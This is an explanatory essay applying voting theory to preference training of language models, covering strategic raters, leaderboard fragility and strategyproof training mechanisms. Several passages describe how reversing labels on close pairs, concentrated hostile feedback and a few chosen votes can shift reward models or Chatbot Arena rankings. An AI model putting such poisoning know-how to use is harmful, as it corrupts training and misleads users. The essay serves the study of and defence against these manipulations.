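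Under IC, two raters agree about a pair of outputs half the time. The raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, presumably because some outputs were plainly better than others. The Perturbed Culture model can represent this shared sense of quality. If each rater has the ranking abc with probability 2/3 and otherwise draws one of the six rankings at random, two raters agree about a pair 72% of the time. The right-hand column below comes from a hand count for five raters with random tie-breaking, not from a published source.

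| Rule | All rankings equally likely | Raters share a sense of quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 0.370 | 0.053 |
| Borda | 0.324 | 0.152 |
| Veto | 0.375 | 0.662 |

Plurality and Borda become much harder to manipulate because a usually wins by a clear margin. Veto becomes much easier to manipulate because raters who agree that c is worst give a and b nearly the same number of points. In 28% of cases, all five raters put c last, and any of them can then settle the tie between a and b. If developers asked a small panel only to flag the worst output, a shared sense of quality would make manipulation easier.

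On some material, raters agree little more often than IC implies. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from a public dataset of chatbot conversations and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. But this disagreement need not reflect different preferences, because the same person may also choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. People who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choice at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

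Some raters may not have a firm preference. In 200 of Wu's trials, participants picked a response and then had to justify their choice on a page that showed the rejected response in its place. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. Calculating the manipulable share means assuming that every voter has a settled ranking, so the share has no clear meaning for a rater who would give a different honest answer next week.

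### One reward model, many prompts

Training a shared reward model changes most of the other assumptions too.

| | Election | Training a shared reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the same options | Every voter | Often only one rater per prompt |
| Ballots per person | One | Often hundreds |
| Result | A winner or a tie | A score for every output |
| What the ballot expresses | The voter's own preference | Often a judgment by the developer's guidelines |

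If only one rater judges a prompt, that prompt is an election with one voter. With three outputs, the rater has no reason to lie about it under plurality, Borda or veto, because the honest ranking already produces the best result available. Any reason to lie comes from the label's effect on other prompts. Suppose a rater who likes short answers sees a pair in which the longer answer is better even by their own standards, because the short one leaves out something important. By choosing the short answer anyway, the rater accepts one wrong label in exchange for shifting the reward model slightly towards brevity on thousands of other prompts. Voting theory usually treats each election separately, so its frequency results don't cover this kind of lie.

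One rater also supplies many ballots. If each InstructGPT prompt went to just one of the 40 or so contractors, they produced an average of more than 800 rankings each. A rater who distorts all of their rankings is like a coalition of voters that doesn't need to coordinate, but on average still supplies only about a fortieth of the data. A rater's share can be much larger on a specialized topic. A lawyer who provides a quarter of the comparisons about legal questions has roughly as much influence on that topic as one voter among four.

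The most important difference is that training produces scores instead of a winner. Suppose 100 raters rank the same three outputs, 70 of them abc, 29 bac and one cba. Under Borda, a beats b by 169 points to 129, so no single rater can change the winner.

Now suppose each output's score is its average number of Borda points, the starting model produces all three outputs equally often, and training makes each output's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If the cba rater reports bca, b's score rises from 1.29 to 1.30 and c's falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The probability of b rises by 0.27 percentage points, while a's falls by 0.14 and c's by 0.13. If a is worth nothing to the rater, they gain when b is worth at least about half as much to them as c. The false ballot therefore has a small effect in training, although it would not change the winner of an election in which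 a leads by 40 points.

How small the effect is depends on how strongly training favours high scores. If the model always produced the highest-scoring output, a rater could make a difference only by changing which output scored highest, so manipulation would again be worthwhile only in close contests. Best-of-N selection, which generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, comes close to this.

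### Why averaging breaks the square-root rule

The argument in this part is not from a published source. It starts with the simplest case, in which a system averages what its raters ask for.

Suppose five raters say how detailed a model's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideals are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7, so honest reports give an average of 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 7, the average rises to 5.6, which is closer to that rater's ideal. With n raters, changing one report from t to x moves the average by

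(x − t) / n.

Any rater whose ideal differs from the average can gain by exaggerating, unless that ideal is already at an end of the scale. A profile is therefore safe from manipulation only when every rater's ideal is either at the average or at an end of the scale. If the five ideals are whole numbers from 0 to 10, drawn independently and with equal chance, only 91 of the 161,051 profiles are safe. In the other 99.94%, at least one rater can manipulate the result by reporting some number between 0 and 10.

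Adding raters makes each opportunity to manipulate less valuable, but no less common. With 50 raters in the same proportions, one rater who reports 10 instead of 7 raises the average only from 5 to 5.06.

The 1/√n rate for plurality, Borda and veto describes how often a large election is close enough for one ballot to change the result. Averaging does not depend on near-ties, so one rater can manipulate nearly every profile, but the gain shrinks roughly as 1/n. The differences between the three rules do not apply to averaging either, because they depend on how often each rule produces near-ties and which voters can exploit them.

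The two settings also create different incentives to manipulate. In a plurality election with three candidates and 10,000 voters under IC, a voter picked in advance can change the result about 0.5% of the time, but the change may be large. When the reports of 10,000 raters are averaged, a rater who reports 10 instead of 7 always raises the average, but by only 0.0003.

A reward model does not literally average ideals, but its scores respond to one rater in a similar way. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a standard approximation for the Bradley-Terry model. A small change in the weight of one comparison changes the fitted scores by about

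−H<sup>−1</sup>g

per unit of weight. Here g is the slope of that comparison's fitting error, and H is the curvature of the total fitting error. H sums contributions from all the comparisons, so it grows roughly in proportion to their number, while g comes from one comparison and does not grow. Each comparison therefore has an effect of order one divided by the total number of comparisons, and a rater who supplies one nth of them has an effect of order 1/n. For a large neural network this is only a rough guide, since some comparisons affect its scores far more than others.

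Raters who choose between two outputs can't report a 10, but they can still exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that an honest rater's answers are partly random and follow the Bradley-Terry model with that rater's own scores. A strategic rater answers as if they had different scores. For example, a rater with a mild preference for short answers might choose them 60% of the time when honest and 100% of the time when strategic. Among 40 raters with equal workloads, this raises the overall share of choices for short answers by one percentage point. (Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can do severe damage in the worst case, but that does not show how often it would happen.)

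Exaggerating can also leave a rater worse off if others exaggerate too. In the five-rater example, if the two raters with an ideal of 4 report 0 and the last rater reports 10, the average is 4. This is worse for the last rater than the average of 5 that results when everyone reports honestly.

### What raters want

Voting theory assumes that voters care who wins, but paid raters may not care much how the model turns out, and their pay usually depends on other things. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that AI training jobs through the recruiting company Mercor pay an average of $105 an hour, and that a job reviewing AI search results pays $50. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. These terms reward speed, and a rater in a hurry is more likely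 to guess than to misreport preferences strategically.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who either judges a pair carefully or saves effort by choosing at random, and a company that offers bonuses to encourage care. The model does not assume that annotators intend to provide bad data. The paper's proposals address carelessness, so they may not deter a strategic rater, who may be very careful.

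Developers also often ask raters to apply a standard instead of their own taste. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Internal documents show that their work is meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. A contractor who follows personal taste instead of such guidelines breaks the rules of the job, but in voting terms casts a sincere ballot. A strategic rater misstates their own taste to shift the combined result.

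There appears to be no documented case of a paid rater misreporting preferences to steer a model towards a result they wanted. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that human labelers might do this, for example to amplify views they favour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also bases its case for the incentive on theory, namely the link with Borda.

The closest reported case to strategic rating is sabotage. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor for several AI companies who admits to sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose to harm training, and at other times paying no attention and choosing at random. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Unlike this saboteur, a strategic rater wants a model closer to their own preferences, and rates truthfully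 whenever that serves this goal better.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that strategic rating is rare, because it would be hard to recognise.

### What raters know and how developers check them

Checking preference judgments is difficult because there is usually no correct answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that annotators legitimately differ, so a disagreement does not show who made a mistake. Liu and colleagues say the industry usually controls quality by comparing annotators with experts. They propose testing instead whether each annotator is self-consistent, which can require fewer checks.

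Neither test is well suited to catching a strategic rater. Someone who always exaggerates in the same direction would pass a consistency test, perhaps more easily than an honest person with mild preferences. Comparison with experts might flag the strategic rater, but it would also flag an honest rater with unusual views. Paying raters for agreement would give them a different reason to misreport, since they would be rewarded for guessing what the others will say.

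Another approach is to trace how individual judgments affect the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) finds that this can reveal complex biases among labelers. The approach might also reveal a deliberate distortion, though not the reason for it.

At least some companies also employ people to audit the raters. Cox reports that reviewers check the work of contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. The reviewers have instructions to look for an overall pattern and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious. Several contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. These audits look for AI-written text and suspiciously fast work, so they would not identify a careful strategic rater.

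Raters have much less information than the manipulator in the exact counts. CBS News reports that job postings usually do not name the developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Contractors discuss examples in Slack channels, according to Cox, and reviewers see other people's work. But discussing a few examples gives raters little knowledge of how all the judgments add up.

This lack of information would matter a great deal in an election, where a false ballot can backfire if the voter misjudges the contest. It gives less protection against manipulation under averaging, where a rater only needs to know whether the average is above or below their ideal. Someone who believes most raters like long answers can exaggerate a preference for short ones without seeing anyone else's judgments, though they would find it hard to tell whether this made any difference.

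Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by users' votes, attract people with clearer motives. A company benefits if its model ranks highly, and it may know which model it is voting for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, tells developers when testing of their model begins and which alias it will have. The site's safeguards include limits on votes from each internet address and systems for detecting bots and malicious users.

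### How few votes can change a public ranking

Leaderboards are more like elections than reward models are, because people pay special attention to whichever model comes first. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous responses, asks which is better, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated the influence of every vote, removed the most influential ones and refitted the model to confirm the result. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a similar method and also tested reversing votes. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader.

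| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

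The two teams' results match exactly on two datasets but differ tenfold on WebDev Arena. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so the true minimum could be lower than both results. Different ways of handling tied votes may also explain part of the gap.

The researchers chose the votes after seeing all the data, while a voter usually acts without knowing which votes will matter, so these numbers do not mean that two dishonest voters could easily change the leader. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking of the models barely moved. Their estimates also depend on what counts as a new leader. If the two models' confidence intervals must not overlap after the change, it takes about 13 times as many changes on average.

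In both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model unexpectedly lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores because each vote's pull is proportional to the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls on its score 19 times as hard as a win. Under Borda, by contrast, swapping two neighbouring candidates on a ballot always moves one point from one to the other, however surprising the new order is.

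MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, whereas users write the questions on Chatbot Arena. They also find that a ranking is more fragile when the leading models' scores are close.

Studies of hostile voting have found that changing a ranking takes more votes, but still a small fraction of the total. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates, using an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena without defences, that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add protections that make such an attack considerably more expensive. Huang and colleagues cite another study in which a few hundred votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

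Careless voting can also noticeably change a ranking. Huang and colleagues summarise a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places.

### How far changed labels move a reward model

Reward models can tolerate many more random errors. Wu trained two of them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a public set of human comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. To halve this gap, Wu had to reverse about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

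One of 40 raters with equal workloads supplies 2.5% of the labels, so even a rater who reversed every answer would fall far short of those levels. But a strategic rater would choose which answers to reverse. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than choosing the clearest pairs. A false answer is also easiest to defend as an honest difference of opinion when the pair is close.

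An average over all pairs also doesn't show whether a rater has shifted the model on one particular subject. The standard accuracy test might not reveal the change either, since Wu found that reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

A small amount of concentrated feedback can have a disproportionate effect on a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that several hundred feedback signals from a hostile user measurably changed a language model trained on them, even when the training data also contained ordinary feedback. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show what raters with ordinary preferences are likely to do.

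Ordinary noise may affect the results more than any one strategic rater does. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and removed the people whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. In a group of five, a single rater would have to change their rating by 66 points to move the average that far.

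## Can preference training be made proof against a strategic rater?

When raters may hold any preferences over three or more outputs, preference training cannot be made strategyproof without sometimes producing a result far worse than the best available. Several proposals remove or reduce the incentive to misreport in narrower settings, but each depends on assumptions about what raters want, what the model can do or what the developers can check. Researchers have tested few of them on language models.

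### How one rater can do great damage

Kleine Buening and colleagues study k raters who each judge a fixed set of n pairs of outputs. A rater's reward for an output is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness, and raters differ only in their weights. A strategic rater answers as if they had other weights. A method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected reward from the final policy by doing this, whatever data the other raters supply.

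The developers want the policy with the highest welfare, meaning the average of the raters' rewards. An obvious method is to estimate each rater's weights and choose the policy that has the highest estimated welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a cautious version of this method is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximizes the worst-off rater's reward.

Their most extreme example uses a feature that nobody cares about. In a numerical version with 11 raters, ten care only about the first feature and each give it a weight of 0.1. The last rater cares only about the second feature, with a weight of 1, the highest allowed, but pretends to care only about the third, also with a weight of 1.

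| Output | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Total reward, true weights | Total reward, reported weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

The method now chooses b. The strategic rater gains 0.01, and the other ten lose 0.99 in total. With more extreme numbers, the welfare from the method's choice can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. More data does not help, because the method would only learn the false weights more precisely.

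The relative loss is so large because the other ten raters care so little. If they each gave the first feature a weight of 1, output a would total 9.9, and the false report could not overturn that. A short calculation, not from a published source, gives a general limit. If the method caps the size of each rater's weights, one lie among k raters can lower average reward by at most 2/k of the range the cap allows. With 40 raters, that is 5%.

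### Why a strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on every strategyproof method, by turning training into an election:

1. Take any election with k voters, and treat each candidate as a possible output for a single prompt. Give each output a feature of its own, so that a rater's weights are simply the values they place on the outputs.
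2. Let each rater value their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and all the others at almost 0.
3. Apply the training method, and call the output it chooses the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
4. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then have a dictator or be limited to a fixed pair of candidates.

Both kinds of rule do badly in some elections. Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The rule chooses a, which has a total value of 1, although b is worth almost k. If only two candidates can ever win, all the voters might rank both near the bottom. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best welfare.

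The proof's extension to methods that choose at random has a gap. It relies on Gibbard's theorem about voting with chance, which requires that no voter can gain by misreporting on any utility scale that fits their ranking. The construction guarantees this only for the scale in step 2. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a randomized method that responds to how strongly raters feel and does better than 1/k.

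Drawing one of k raters at random and choosing that rater's favourite output guarantees, on average, at least 1/k of the total value of the best output for the group, as long as no output has a negative value for any rater. Each rater has a 1/k chance of being drawn, and the rater who is drawn gets at least as much value as the best output for the group would give them.

With 40 raters, 1/k is only 2.5%. But the proof requires just one bad election for each method, so it doesn't show how common such elections are. Suppose the 40 raters rank three outputs under impartial culture (IC) and value their first, second and third choices at 1, 1/2 and 0. Following a random rater then achieves about 90% of the best welfare on average, according to a rough calculation that is again not from a published source.

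### Taking the median

Combining reports by their median instead of their average can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Among the five raters who wanted a level of detail of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7, the last can raise the average by reporting 10 instead of 7, but the median stays at 5. That rater can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 7. A report of 0, for example, lowers it to 4.

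Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence region around each fitted set, large enough to contain the weights the rater actually used with high probability.
3. Choose one set of weights from each region, and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a collection of plausible medians.
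4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any plausible median, and pick the policy with the highest score.

The method needs a "hyperrectangle" condition, meaning that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature's average level as high as possible if the feature's median weight across raters is positive, and as low as possible if it is negative. In effect, raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by voting for the direction they like less.

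Real features often conflict. For example, an answer can hardly be both very brief and very thorough. Things can go wrong if the model can produce only two outputs: a, which has 0.5 of each feature, and b, which has 0.75 of the first and none of the second.

| Rater | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Value of a | Value of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
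| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Median weights | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The median weights favour a, although two of the three raters prefer b. If rater 1 reports a weight of 0 on the second feature, the median weight on that feature falls to 0 and b wins. The median is therefore no longer strategyproof.

Even under the hyperrectangle condition, the guarantee is only approximate. If the method knew each rater's reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. But it has to estimate them, and an honest rater with a mild preference risks an error that reverses the sign of a weight. Exaggerating makes such an error less likely. The possible gain from lying is at most a constant times

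κ√(d/n),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is smaller when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies better. With 15 features and 800 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.14. With 4,000 features, it is 2.2, so the guarantee means little for a model with many features and few comparisons per rater.

The method also reduces welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss by two terms, one of order √(d/k) and the other of order k√(d/n). To keep the second term constant, doubling the number of raters (k) requires four times as many comparisons from each of them (n), even if they all want the same thing.

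The first term is meant to vanish as the number of raters grows, but the proof relies on the false assumption that the median always approaches the average. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The average weight is −0.34, but the median is 0.1 however many raters there are, so the method maximizes a feature it should minimize to raise average welfare. The method therefore needs a further condition to converge to the best policy, such as opinions spread symmetrically around the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues support their method with proofs, not experiments on language models.

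### Limiting each rater to a vote

The median works by ignoring how strongly raters feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to each choice that a finished model makes between two options. The developers use each rater's reported weights to work out which option that rater would choose, then decide by majority vote or another rule under which extra support never hurts an option. Every such method is strategyproof if rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, and so is following a randomly drawn rater for each choice. A single model that answers partly at random can match, as closely as desired, the welfare that this random-rater method gives each rater.

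This is consistent with the 1/k limit, whose proof needs at least three outputs for the same prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can also be strategyproof, which complicates the case for strategic rating. They assume that the system is given the same mix of choices in use as in training, and that it picks each option with the probability predicted by the fitted Bradley-Terry model. Each rater's expected reward is then the same as if the system answered every query by drawing one of its raters at random and following that rater's choice.

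Under these conditions, a rater who prefers short answers gains nothing by choosing a short answer that is worse even by their own standards. The false choice does shift the model towards brevity on other prompts, but the rater's gains and losses over all prompts add up to the same loss as if the choice had affected only that one prompt.

The exact result holds only if honest raters always choose the option they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other option, a rater with a mild preference can still gain by always choosing the preferred one. The result also does not cover systems that always produce the highest-scoring output.

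Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The last dataset had 2,387 raters and described each response by 15 features. In all four datasets, following a randomly chosen rater lost only a limited share of the highest possible welfare. In theory the loss has no limit, because a small group may strongly oppose something that most people only slightly prefer. The 1/k guarantee does not apply here, since rewards can be negative. The researchers calculated these effects from fitted weights and did not train a language model with the methods.

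A simpler safeguard is to limit how many comparisons one person supplies, or how much their weights can count. This reduces the damage from a lie but doesn't remove the reason to tell it. Robust training methods have a similar limitation, because strategic answers may not look like errors. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, present a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that detects probable labelling errors. Removing those errors from a public dataset released by Anthropic improved the results of several training methods.

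### Paying for the truth

Payments can make honesty the best choice even for people who care how the model turns out. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its reward function and its size. The company then maximizes the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for how far the trained model moves from the starting one.

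Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences. If it likes some outputs more than others and places at least some value on all of them, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive by charging each group for the loss it causes the others. This is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool in auction theory.

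For example, suppose one group values model b at 6 and a at 0, while the others together value a at 7 and b at 0. If everyone reports honestly, the company chooses a, and the first group pays nothing. If that group claims to value b at 10, the company chooses b, but the group must pay 7 for a model it values at 6.

Honesty is then each group's best strategy, whatever the others report. If the company's estimates of the reported rewards are off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. The main drawback is that each group requires an extra training run to find out what the others would have received without it. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early or replacing them with saved versions of the main model, though the saved versions weaken the guarantee.

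The researchers tested the payments with versions of the language model Llama 2 and two groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. To save computation, the researchers chose the final model from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but its higher payment more than cancelled the gain. Honesty was best in every case they report, although they tried only these two kinds of lie.

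The scheme suits customers better than hired raters because it assumes that groups can put a monetary value on the model and will pay according to their reports. A hired rater expects to be paid and may never use the model.

Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers relate to other people's, since there is often no correct answer to check. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a scheme in which one rater compares outputs a and b, a second compares c with b, and a third compares c with a. If the first rater reports that a is better than b, they earn a bonus when the second prefers c to b and pay a penalty when the third prefers c to a. A rater who really prefers a to b should expect c to do better against b than against a, so an honest answer has the higher expected payment.

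Honesty is the best strategy in this scheme only if the other raters are honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. Raters would earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. The proof assumes that all raters observe the same underlying quality with some noise, and that they care only about their expected pay. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on data about sushi preferences and music listening, not on language models.

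Even raters who care only about money may not value every extra point equally, for instance if only those whose score passes a threshold get a bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for questions with two possible answers in which honesty gives the best chance of passing any threshold. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a scheme meant to encourage effort as well as honesty, but they have not yet proved that it has the properties they want.

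A rater who also wants to steer the model will compare the payment with what they would gain by lying. Since one comparison usually changes a large model very little, a small payment might be enough to keep most people honest. It would not deter someone who cares a great deal about the result.

Developers can also tie raters' pay to their answers on hidden test questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends questions that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. These can expose careless raters, but a strategic rater could answer the obvious questions honestly and lie only about close pairs.

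### Giving accurate raters more weight

Instead of paying raters for accuracy, developers can give accurate raters more influence. In the method that Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose, raters report the probability that one response is better than another. The developers combine these reports in a weighted average, train the model, and later observe which response customers actually preferred. They then multiply each rater's weight by

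1 − α × (the rater's average squared error),

where α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence.

A rater minimizes their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. If a rater believes the chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If this rater held the same belief about every pair, and were right about the odds, they would end with about three times as much weight by reporting honestly as by exaggerating.

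Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting maximizes a rater's total weight over time. They also compare the method's squared error with that of the most accurate rater, who can be identified only afterwards. The total extra error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero. With equal weights, that average may not approach zero. Hao and Duan tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, using DPO for training. But they generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the test shows how the weights behave, not how real people respond.

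The proof assumes that raters want as much weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters would care about the final policy. Such a rater could build up weight with honest answers and then use it to lie about a subject that matters to them.

Whether the median is truthful also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan conclude that it is not truthful, because raters in their model want the system to adopt their own report. In the example about levels of detail, the rater whose ideal is 7 would then report 5 to be the median.

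Weighting by accuracy makes the most sense when there is a fact to check. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the method to questions such as whether a road is congested, which sensor data can settle later. Their new version tolerates limited error in that data. The paper also adapts the method to cases where only one person answers in each round, and reports clear gains over other methods in language model experiments based on real datasets.

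On matters of taste, the later "correct answer" is only what customers preferred. A rater who predicts the majority's preference therefore gains influence over one who honestly reports unusual tastes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead tests the reliability of anonymous users by showing them responses from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model's response as a sign of reliability. A user with unusual tastes could look unreliable by this test as well.

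Weighting raters by consistency has a similar drawback. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the most consistent raters judged content more harmful than the least consistent ones did. Giving them more weight would therefore make the model's standards stricter, even if every rater answered honestly.
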